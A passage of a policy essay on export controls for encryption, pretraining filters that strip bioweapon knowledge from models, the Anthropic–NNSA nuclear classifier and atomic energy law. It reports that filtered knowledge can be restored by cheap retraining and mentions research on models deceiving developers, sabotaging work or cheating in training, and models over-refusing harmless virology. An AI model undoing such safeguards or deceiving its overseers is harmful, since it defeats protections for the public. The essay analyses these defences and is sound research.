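President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in November 1996. The new rule (Federal Register, 1996) let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop or sell encryption with a way to recover the keys. As with Clipper, the government offered a benefit in exchange for key recovery, this time access to foreign markets. In 1998 it retreated from this demand and relaxed the controls on 56-bit products generally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government announced in September 1999 that companies could export encryption of any key length to most buyers after a technical review, except in countries it linked to terrorism. The rules followed in January 2000, but some controls remained, and cryptographers still had to notify the government about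 some of their software.

The courts explain less of this than people often suppose. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish source code. No judge ordered the government to let companies sell strong finished products abroad, which was the more valuable concession. The changes of 1996 and 1998 came before any appeals court had ruled against the government. The lawsuits may well have influenced the looser treatment of published source code in 2000. But each rule change also helped the government in court. The 1996 transfer led the D.C. Circuit to return Karn's case undecided, and the 2000 relaxation had the same effect on Bernstein's and Junger's cases. The government had also avoided an appeals ruling in the *Progressive* case by dropping it.

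American companies feared foreign competition in encryption software, but they faced little of it in 1996. One survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but when the National Research Council examined the brochures for some of the foreign ones, it found serious weaknesses, including a British product that accepted a one-character key. The council also cited a government study that found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. But American companies made about half their sales abroad and didn't want to wait until rivals had caught up.

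Industry pressure probably best explains why the government loosened the controls. The concessions in 1992, 1996 and 1998 all widened what companies could sell, and the first came from a deal with their trade association. Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996) reported that the Business Software Alliance, another industry lobby, called 56-bit keys the minimum for staying competitive. The National Research Council had just recommended easy exports at that length, and the government allowed them within months, though with the key-recovery condition.

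The study also answered officials' long-standing argument that outsiders could not judge the policy without knowing the secrets behind it. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances. They concluded that classified details mattered in particular cases but were not essential to the public debate, and the whole committee judged that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The academics who negotiated with the NSA in 1980 had no clearances, so they could not have said this with the same authority.

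The intelligence agencies could reply that they had only promised delay. The National Research Council agreed that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide, because American companies dominated the market and few foreign companies offered convenient alternatives. It is hard to say how much the controls slowed it, because few Americans used encryption either, though they were free to, and much of the world may not have been interested. Major powers had their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect. The delay was therefore most useful against people and governments that depended on ordinary commercial software, and the public cannot know what the NSA learned from them.

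Delaying the spread of strong encryption may have been worthwhile in the 1980s, when few civilians needed it and few outsiders could break even a short key. By 1996 a student could break a 40-bit key, so the limit also exposed users to thieves and foreign spies. The agencies gained intelligence from a policy that put people who had never heard of it at risk. Officials should have had to show regularly that the benefit still justified that risk, but the Munitions List did not require periodic review.

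### How far the rulings reach model weights

These cases matter for AI because a government that wanted to stop a company from releasing an open-weight model might also require an export licence. The code that trains a model or filters its data is ordinary source code, which is protected under *Junger*. The weights are a harder case because nobody writes them line by line or can read ideas in them as a cryptographer can in Snuffle. They are closer to object code, whose protection Fletcher left undecided.

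A developer could still argue that researchers communicate by sharing weights, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. A written description would have been a poor substitute for anyone who wanted to test the models. The Sixth Circuit gave this argument some support when it said that a functional use should not by itself remove protection. But the court was discussing code that programmers read and write, and another court could easily decide that weights are a machine part.

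Even if weights are speech, the government might have a stronger case for restricting them than it had for encryption. It never claimed that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate and direct harm to the nation, but it might well claim this about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Judge Warren's ruling against *The Progressive* suggests that a trial judge might accept the claim on weak evidence. An exception for print would also be impractical for a large model, which has many billions of weights, whereas Snuffle fitted on four pages.

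The First Amendment also restricts only the government. If a company deletes virology papers from its own training data, none of these rulings gives a researcher the right to have them restored. A law requiring the deletion would raise a different constitutional question from Bernstein's, because he wanted permission to publish a finished work, whereas the law would force the company to change what its product could output.

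## AI developers that remove hazardous knowledge from their own models

An AI company can delete documents from its own training data without anyone's permission. In August 2025, two research teams published experiments with this kind of filtering. One team was from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The other was from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered the training data of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The EleutherAI team published by far the most detail, so outsiders can follow each of its choices.

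### Building the filter

The EleutherAI team, O'Brien and colleagues, wanted a model that knew little about biological weapons but was otherwise normal. They took their definition of hazardous knowledge from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that other researchers had written on six subjects, including dual-use virology and bioterrorism. The questions are harmless but close to dangerous material, so a model that can't answer them probably can't help much with a weapon. Those researchers had also gathered 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues set out to remove anything that resembled the papers.

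Their filter begins with a blocklist of technical terms. They had a language model read 15,231 of the papers, pick out terms that seldom occur in ordinary writing, and then check that each was relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that appeared mostly in general biology. The final list of 6,178 terms includes the names of dangerous virus families, but also terms as ordinary as "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "bioinformatics". A document that contains fewer than two of these terms enters the training set without further checks.

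The rest go to a classifier, which the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scores each document between 0 and 1, and the filter removes those that score above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues tried several versions. The strictest skipped the classifier and removed every document with two blocked terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training set, or about 34.5 million. A version with a threshold of 0.5 removed only 0.94 per cent, just under 4 million. The strictest version therefore removed about nine times as many documents, although both used the same blocklist and the same definition of hazardous knowledge.

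### What the filtered models lost

The team then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, so the team discarded 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the strictly filtered one 35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In a harder format, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them, the unfiltered model scored 36 per cent and the strictly filtered one 24 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The harder format is probably the better measure of knowledge, since models are less able to work out the answer by elimination.

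Filtering did little visible damage to other abilities. The average score on four general tests was 56.1 per cent without filtering, 55.5 with the strictest filter and 57.9 with a milder one. But these tests mostly cover everyday reasoning, reading and a broad range of academic subjects, so a loss of specialist knowledge about, say, hepatitis B would barely change the scores.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on papers like those they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner. Some of these safeguards failed even when the team retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not restore any of the filtered knowledge.

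The computing needed to overcome this resistance is inexpensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study from October 2026, estimates that one such retraining run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expected the main obstacle to be getting good texts, because the WMDP papers and questions had cost more than $200,000 to put together. That obstacle would be more likely to stop an amateur than a government laboratory, which already employs people who know what to read.

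The filtered models could still use information that a user supplied. When given summaries of biology papers, they did well on 1,000 questions the team had based on those summaries. Another technique, which scrambles a model's internal handling of hazardous text, prevented this, but none of the defenses the team tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from a filtered model's ability to use supplied text, by giving only trusted scientists a database of the missing papers.

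### The harmless documents

The team also looked at a small random sample of the documents that a milder version of the filter had removed. It included a study of hepatitis B patients, a review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease, and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. It also included an article about a college basketball tournament that Covid cut short, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that their filters probably make many such mistakes, but they didn't measure how many because someone would have had to label a huge number of documents by hand.

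In a test collection, the blocklist found 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Hazardous biology is much rarer on the web than in that collection, so an even larger share of the documents flagged there would probably be harmless.

When hazardous documents are rare, even an accurate filter can remove more harmless documents than hazardous ones. Suppose that a developer has 500 million documents and that 0.1 per cent of them, or 500,000, are hazardous. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It removes 475,000 hazardous documents and misses 25,000. It also removes about 5 million of the 499.5 million harmless documents, so fewer than one in eleven of the documents it removes is hazardous.

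Those 5 million documents are unlikely to be a random selection, because most will come from the fields closest to the hazardous material. If 10 million of the developer's documents concern biology and medicine, and four-fifths of the wrongly deleted documents are among them, the filter deletes 40 per cent of the model's training material on those fields, even though the developer could truthfully report an error rate of 1 per cent.

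### What a threshold implies

The developer can change these numbers by moving the filter's threshold. The table adds a more lenient and a stricter setting of the same hypothetical filter.

| Setting | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 400,000 | 100,000 | 499,500 |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%) | 475,000 | 25,000 | 4,995,000 |
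| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%) | 495,000 | 5,000 | 24,975,000 |

Going from the lenient setting to the middle one removes another 75,000 hazardous documents and about 4.5 million harmless ones, or 60 harmless documents for each hazardous one. Going from the middle to the strict setting removes only 20,000 more hazardous documents and nearly 20 million more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each. A better classifier would improve the results at every setting, but someone would still have to choose a setting. That choice depends on how much ordinary virology a society should give up to keep one more dangerous paper out of a model, which is a question about values that knowing how to train a classifier doesn't help answer.

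A filter's threshold implies how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. Suppose a classifier's score is the true probability *p* that a document is hazardous. Let *H* be the harm of keeping a hazardous document and *B* the harm of deleting a harmless one. Deleting the document is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). A threshold of 0.5 is therefore right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. In their milder filters, O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105, which would be right if keeping a hazardous document were about 94 times as bad as deleting a harmless one. They didn't derive the threshold from a comparison of these harms. They reported choosing a value that removed about 5 per cent of the documents in the last stage of training, and said they had preferred to remove too much.

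*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported a threshold of 0.939. If the classifier's scores were true probabilities, this threshold would mean that deleting a harmless document is about 15 times as bad as keeping a hazardous one. Presumably nobody at Anthropic believes this. Classifiers' scores are often not true probabilities, and 0.9 from one may mean the same as 0.1 from another. An outsider who knows only the threshold can therefore tell almost nothing about the value judgement behind it. She would also need the error rates, preferably broken down by field.

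### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The filtered model scored 30.8 per cent on hazardous questions, compared with 33.7 per cent for an unfiltered model and 25 per cent for guessing. They described this as a 33 per cent reduction because the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model barely knew the subject, so the result is little evidence of what filtering would do to a model that knew it well. Filtering caused no significant loss of general abilities at the chosen threshold, while more aggressive settings mainly damaged performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

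Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they had a language model write some. A large Claude model with written instructions about what to flag did best on these documents. But when they added it to their filter as a second check, the resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspected that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a similar difficulty with a separate classifier for nuclear conversations. A developer can evidently be wrong about how well its own filter works, and it finds out only by training a model on the filtered data, which most outsiders cannot afford to do.

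### Do larger models change the picture?

All of these models are small, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this with medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and compared deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases in them.

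Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. At the largest size, hiding the medical tokens left a model no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical licensing questions, and its answer to a question about bone cysts described them as a type of bacteria. It was slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse in other subjects. Token filtering also seems a promising way to remove less harmless text, because an article about a cancelled basketball tournament would lose only a few words about Covid.

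Medicine is a huge field with its own vocabulary, so a classifier may recognise it more easily than it would the few dangerous facts inside virology. But using medicine as the stand-in also shows how general the method is. Two researchers removed the knowledge of an entire profession from a model, and they could presumably have done the same with law or religion. They also found that a poor classifier can still filter effectively if the developer lowers the threshold enough. This deletes more harmless text, so a developer with a bad classifier may be tempted to leave its users with a less useful model.

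Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a leading unlearning method, which trains a finished model to respond to medical text with random internal activity. In the largest models, retraining needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens to undo unlearning as to undo token filtering. Before retraining, the unlearned model was worse at medicine than the filtered ones, so a developer who did not test retraining would have wrongly judged unlearning the stronger safeguard. Much of the unlearned model's knowledge came back almost as soon as retraining began.

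In the October 2026 study, researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of prose. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. As with language models, the filter had a greater effect on larger models, reducing their skill with viral proteins more. But further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the skill, for less than $80 even in the largest model.

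It is unclear whether retraining would be a serious obstacle in the far larger models that companies sell. In the protein models, the cost of recovery rose steeply with size. Larger protein models also needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share. The evidence so far supports filtering only as a way to make misuse of open-weight models slower and more expensive.

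### The viruses missing from biological models

Some developers of biological models already leave viruses out of their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* gives two examples. The training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. This made ESM3-open much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

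These exclusions are broad. Evo 2 gives less help to a plant scientist studying a virus that kills cassava or a team working on a vaccine. The protein study compared filters of different breadth. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11 per cent of the data, while the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 per cent. In a mid-sized model, the widest filter removed 42 times as much data as the narrowest but caused only 1.6 times as much loss of skill with viral proteins. Developers could get much of the effect from a narrow filter, although the wider filter's effect increased more with model size.

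The loss also varied across virus families. In the largest model, about three-quarters of the measured loss was in performance on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, because the unfiltered model performed best on that family. On one test, which involved predicting the effects of mutations, the filter made almost no difference for the influenza family. A filter can only remove skill that a model would otherwise have had, and that skill may not involve the most dangerous viruses.

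The biological exclusions are unusually easy to inspect. Biologists have public catalogues of viruses, so the developers can describe in one sentence which genomes they left out of Evo 2's training data, and a researcher whose virus is missing knows to use another tool. People can also use that description to work out which genomes to put back, and researchers have already improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by retraining it on them. But such a simple rule would be easy to guess, so the developers would gain little by hiding it.

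### Marking knowledge instead of deleting it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model needs to know hazardous material to refuse the right questions. A model that has learned only to refuse tends to refuse everything that looks similar to a hazardous question. Their method, *token inoculation*, puts a special marker in front of hazardous sentences during a further round of training. They then teach the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The developer never gives the public the marker, so users get the refusal. Users can't get the answer by typing the marker into a question.

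Token inoculation was applied to several existing models. In one with 14 billion weights, the score on WMDP-Bio fell from 79 per cent to 18 (below chance, because a refusal counts as wrong), while the average on ordinary subjects fell from 80 to 74. Plain refusal training cut the WMDP-Bio score to 2 per cent but the ordinary average to 48. When the model had to write its own answers, token inoculation led it to refuse 88 per cent of the hazardous questions and 30 per cent of the harmless virology questions, compared with 48 per cent of the harmless ones after plain refusal training. This is a clear improvement, but the model still refuses too many harmless questions for the method to be called selective.

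Rathi and Radford's results seem to contradict the argument that a model must know about a subject to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing more non-medical questions. But this only required the model to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. When Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models could distinguish neurology from infectious disease, the models did poorly. A model that doesn't know a field may therefore be good enough at refusing questions about the whole field, but a developer who wants to block one part of virology and allow the rest probably needs a model that knows both.

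Lee and colleagues compared marking with unlearning and refusal training but not with data filtering, so nobody yet knows whether marking or filtering works better on the same model. Marking works only while the company keeps the weights private, because the model still contains the knowledge. That makes it unsuitable for open-weight models and risky if someone steals the weights. However, a company could reverse marking for a trusted laboratory without training a new model, which it can't do after deleting a paper from the training data.

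### What developers tell the public

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers had not released the code they used to filter harmful content, and that recent reports tended to reveal less than older ones. It lists ten models whose reports did not mention such a filter, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and an early version of Claude. In its report on Gemini, Google stated only that it removed harmful content according to its own policies.

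Stranisci and Hardmeier use "harm" to mean abuse and discrimination, not weapons, so their survey is indirect evidence here. It does suggest that the public learns little about filters in general, and that this can hide the filters' side effects. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's own test, one well-known list of offensive words removed 4.2 per cent of the sentences that named Western women but 2.3 per cent of those that named Western men. Nobody intended this effect, and outsiders could discover it because the list was public.

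Companies have disclosed even less about weapons filters. OpenAI wrote in the document that accompanied gpt-oss that it had removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had built for GPT-4o (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues reviewed similar statements by several leading developers. None of the developers gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had judged the result.

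Anthropic was more open than most, since it published its method and some of its failures. But it defined harmful content itself, in written rules it calls a constitution, and it did not publish the list of hazardous names used in one version of the filter. The company described an experiment in its post and did not say whether it had trained any commercial Claude model this way.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that it is difficult to define the boundary of hazardous knowledge, and they borrowed the definition in WMDP-Bio without examining it. WMDP-Bio was released without its keyword list or a record of which paper each question came from, so a virologist who thinks the boundary is in the wrong place can't fully trace how it was chosen. She can still run the EleutherAI team's code, show that it deletes papers on hepatitis, and publish a better version. She has no way to find out whether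 OpenAI's filter deletes the same papers, so she can't object if it does.

### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers have reasonable arguments for deciding themselves what to remove. They know their data, and they can train models to test a filter. Few outsiders could do this, since even O'Brien and colleagues' small models required a computing contract worth $476,000. A filter also has to be ready before training begins, so a slow public process could delay every new model. The company owns the product and may not want it to explain how to make weapons. Publishing a list of the deleted papers would also be risky.

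AI developers' expertise only partly justifies letting them decide. They know how to train models, but virologists and biosecurity specialists are better judges of whether a paper on viruses is dangerous. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of which biology questions models refuse, 15 such specialists wrote 542 prompts and had to agree on each one. They sorted biology into three groups. They would keep potentially catastrophic knowledge out of training data altogether, open general dual-use research to verified scientists, and have models always answer questions about the rest. In their view, only a tiny fraction of biology belongs in the most restricted group. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter deleted more than 8 per cent of documents across all subjects.

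Marshall and colleagues also point out that a malicious user can combine answers from several models if each company decides for itself what to remove. This is a good argument for a common standard, but if all the companies delete the same papers, a vaccine researcher can't switch to a competitor that kept them. SecureBio, the private organisation behind the test, is also no more accountable to the public than an AI company is. Its specialists have a better claim to know where the danger is, but they have no better claim to decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

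Speed is a weaker argument against reviewing filters than it seems. The EleutherAI team's filter took about a day and a half to run, a small part of the time needed to train a large model. Developers also reuse filters. OpenAI used the same one for GPT-4o and for gpt-oss, which it released more than a year later, so a reviewer would have had plenty of time to examine it between releases.

Owning a model gives a developer a weaker claim to decide what knowledge to remove if the model is open-weight than if it is the company's own chatbot. Other companies and universities build on the open model, so their systems lack the same knowledge, and few of them could afford to train a replacement that had it.

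The best reason for secrecy is the danger of publishing lists. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their dataset of filtered documents as a precaution, even though their material was fairly harmless. They explained in a blog post that they could be relatively open because they were filtering only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A team filtering actual dangerous knowledge would have good reason to publish less.

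But this justifies hiding only the documents and the detailed keywords. A company could name the subjects it filters, report what share of each field it removed, and estimate how much of the removed material was harmless. None of this would help a poisoner much. The Energy Department similarly publishes lists of the nuclear subjects it presumes to be open while keeping its detailed guides secret. Stella Biderman, one of the EleutherAI team, told Fortune that companies also keep quiet for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright. Those may be sensible business reasons, but they are unrelated to preventing people from getting weapons.

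### From weapons to texts about AI

Chen and colleagues suggest also using filters to remove AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive its developers, sabotage their work or cheat in training. A model that wasn't trained on descriptions of these strategies might be less able to carry them out and less likely to try them. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work on how much discussion of AI safety common training sets contain, with the hope of training models without it.

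This is reasonable to study, and both proposals were made in public, where other researchers can object. But whereas a filter for weapons knowledge protects the public from people who misuse a model, this one would shape how the model itself behaves. It would also remove knowledge about the AI industry's own products. A journalist or regulator might ask a chatbot how AI models have misled their testers and get a poor answer because the company that made it had deleted the research. The company would have a safety reason for deleting it but would also benefit from the public's ignorance, so it would be a bad sole judge of how much to delete.

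O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering abusive text out of training data had sometimes made models easier to manipulate, although filtering out biology had worked well. They suggest that filtering works well for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. If they are right, removing papers on deception might keep a model from learning particular deceptive techniques without making it more honest.

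## Nuclear weapons knowledge in AI models

Developers can read virology papers before deleting them from a model's training data, but the most dangerous facts about nuclear weapons are classified as Restricted Data. A company whose staff have no security clearances is therefore not allowed to learn exactly which facts to keep out of its model. Anthropic has tried to address this problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons.

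### A year of secret testing

The NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024. Its staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the first public report of the work. Anthropic believed nobody had used such an advanced model in a top secret setting before. The company did not disclose the results, so the public doesn't know whether either model could have helped anyone build a bomb.

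After about a year, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a security classification level that Anthropic's staff could access. They used it to build a classifier for conversations, according to Anthropic's August 2025 announcement of the system.

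Because the NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, they then tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 of these prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made changes and tried again.

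The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right about 96.2 per cent of all prompts. Its only errors were missed harmful prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8 per cent must be 5.2 per cent of the harmful share, which means about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 80.

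Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions, but it soon flagged real users who were only talking about the news, after events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the headlines. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. Anthropic also reported that the classifier had caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers were deliberately asking alarming questions. Anthropic did not disclose the false-alarm rate for real traffic or the percentage of conversations the classifier monitors.

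### After the announcement

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. No other developer appears to have announced a nuclear filter built with the NNSA.

OpenAI has tested its models for nuclear risks using only unclassified information. *Deep research*, its safety report for a research tool released in February 2025, describes 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and a second set on expert knowledge. OpenAI concluded that the tool could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but cautioned that it had used no Restricted Data and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department. Models have become far more capable since then, so the reassurance is out of date.

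OpenAI has since worked more closely with the Department of Energy, though for other purposes. OpenAI's *US Department of Energy collaboration* describes an agreement to exchange expertise on scientific subjects such as fusion. The Los Alamos laboratory runs OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer it uses for classified work.

On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, Associated Press). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear whether the joint work on nuclear safeguards survived.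 Anthropic can presumably keep running the classifier alone, but it would need the NNSA's help to learn that an indicator was wrong or missing.

### Who can see what

The NNSA knows which facts are secret, but it tested the classifier on invented prompts rather than real conversations. Anthropic sees the real conversations but can't tell whether the indicators leave out something important or cover too much. The public can't inspect the indicators or the classifier's decisions.

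There is a good case for some of this secrecy. Hardly anyone outside the weapons programme can lawfully compare a chatbot's answer with a real bomb design. Publishing the indicators would be as risky as publishing a list of deleted papers, and silent monitoring reveals less than a refusal does. Congress also gave the Energy Department its authority over nuclear secrets by law, whereas a company has no such mandate for its own virology filter.

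That authority covers Restricted Data, but the classifier monitors conversations, most of which contain none. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what happens to a user whose conversation the classifier flags. The company also recommended the partnership as a model for "other national security domains". Congress has never passed anything like the Atomic Energy Act for most of those domains, so secret indicators would have a much weaker legal basis there.

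The NNSA isn't an entirely independent judge of Anthropic either, because an agency that relies on a product may be reluctant to find it dangerous. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, one of the NNSA's weapons laboratories, before the president's order.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier protects anything. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never saw nuclear secrets. She calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises her criticism from the journalist Matthew Gault's October 2025 article of the same name.

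Khlaaf correctly notes that Anthropic has published no evidence that Claude contains any secrets, but a model can produce a secret it has never read. Morland worked out much of the hydrogen bomb from public material and interviews, and current models can derive results that appear in none of their training texts. The NNSA presumably tested whether Claude could do this with weapons. Outsiders can't tell whether the classifier is necessary as long as the test results stay secret.

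Another reason for doubt is that a bomb requires more than knowledge. OpenAI pointed out that fissile material and the plants that make it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. Governments are the most likely to overcome these obstacles, and they can employ their own physicists. The classifier may therefore matter less than a similar one for biological weapons, where the materials are easier to get.

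A filter that flags nuclear conversations could still be a nuisance to legitimate users, some of whom are already very careful. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025) describes researchers trying out ChatGPT on their own field. They asked about OpenMC, an open-source program for simulating neutrons, and avoided two export-controlled programs and anything else that seemed sensitive. A company that counts wrongly flagged conversations will miss people like them, because they never ask the questions that might be flagged.

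### Does atomic energy law already cover chatbots?

Anthropic joined the partnership voluntarily. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already give the government much stronger powers over AI models, whether or not a developer cooperates.

They write that a chatbot that gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces. A chatbot can't be prosecuted, so a court would have to decide which person or company did the communicating. The developer resembles a publisher, since it built the system and its servers send out the text, but nobody at the developer reads an answer before the user does. Judge Warren held that the Act's verbs include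 printing an article, but he was dealing with editors who had read the article and decided to print it.

Chatbots also sometimes make things up, and a false bomb design presumably isn't a secret. To prove that an answer contained Restricted Data, the government would probably have to confirm that it was correct, which officials normally refuse to do.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that if the public could retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, its weights might have been "born secret", meaning secret from the moment training encoded the information. They add that this might apply only to the weights "attributable to the nuclear information". The narrower version is technically unrealistic because nobody can neatly separate those weights from the rest, so a court would probably have to treat either the whole model as secret or none of it.

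The clearest candidate for coverage under the Act would be a model that a weapons laboratory had trained on its own classified data. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how results from the laboratories' simulations could be fed back into training AI models. The case for coverage is weaker when a model learned only from public pages and can work out a secret when asked, because its weights are closer to a general knowledge of physics than to a copy of a classified document.

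The Act also makes it hard to treat open and closed models differently. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a developer can prevent a closed model from revealing secrets, perhaps only the outputs are born secret and not the model. This would be a sensible policy, but it fits the Act badly because Restricted Data is defined by subject matter. A good filter might be evidence that the company had communicated nothing, but it wouldn't change what the weights contain. Read literally, the Act could leave a company with secret weights on commercial servers and engineers without clearances working on them every day.

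To win a conviction, the government must also prove the defendant's state of mind. An ordinary AI company does not intend to injure the United States, so prosecutors would rely on the weaker standard, "reason to believe". Zhang and Henderson think developers' own warnings could count against them, and quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that its models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

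This would punish candour, since a company that tested its models and published its worries would be easier to convict than one that never tested them. It also stretches the Act's wording. A general warning about future models is weak evidence that a company had reason to believe a particular model would reveal a particular secret. A private warning from the NNSA about that model would be much stronger evidence, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to consult the agency.

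### What is left for the states

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made the developers of certain AI models liable for mass casualties from weapons that their models helped to create. The bill did not become law. Zhang and Henderson doubt that the nuclear part would have survived in court. Under a doctrine called *field preemption*, a federal law can cover a subject so completely that states may not regulate it. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may do this for nuclear information, partly because it has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state powers.

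The argument that federal law preempts state law is persuasive against a state law that lists the nuclear facts a model may not disclose. State officials would be drawing a boundary that Congress assigned a federal agency to draw, usually without seeing the guides that define it. The argument is weaker against a law that only makes companies pay after a disaster. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal nuclear law did not bar punitive damages under state law against a company whose plutonium had contaminated a worker.

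Nuclear preemption would also leave states free to regulate what models disclose about chemical and biological weapons, unless Congress stopped them by other means. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), the House of Representatives passed a moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but it was left out of the final bill, and congressional Republicans tried a new version that November. The National Interest (2025) cited the 1954 Act as a reason to have one clear, central set of rules for AI. The Act put one federal agency in charge of reactors, and that agency then wrote rules for them. If federal law bars states from regulating what models disclose about nuclear weapons, and no federal agency explains how the Act applies to models, nobody will be regulating this risk in practice.

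### An open-weight model that works out a secret

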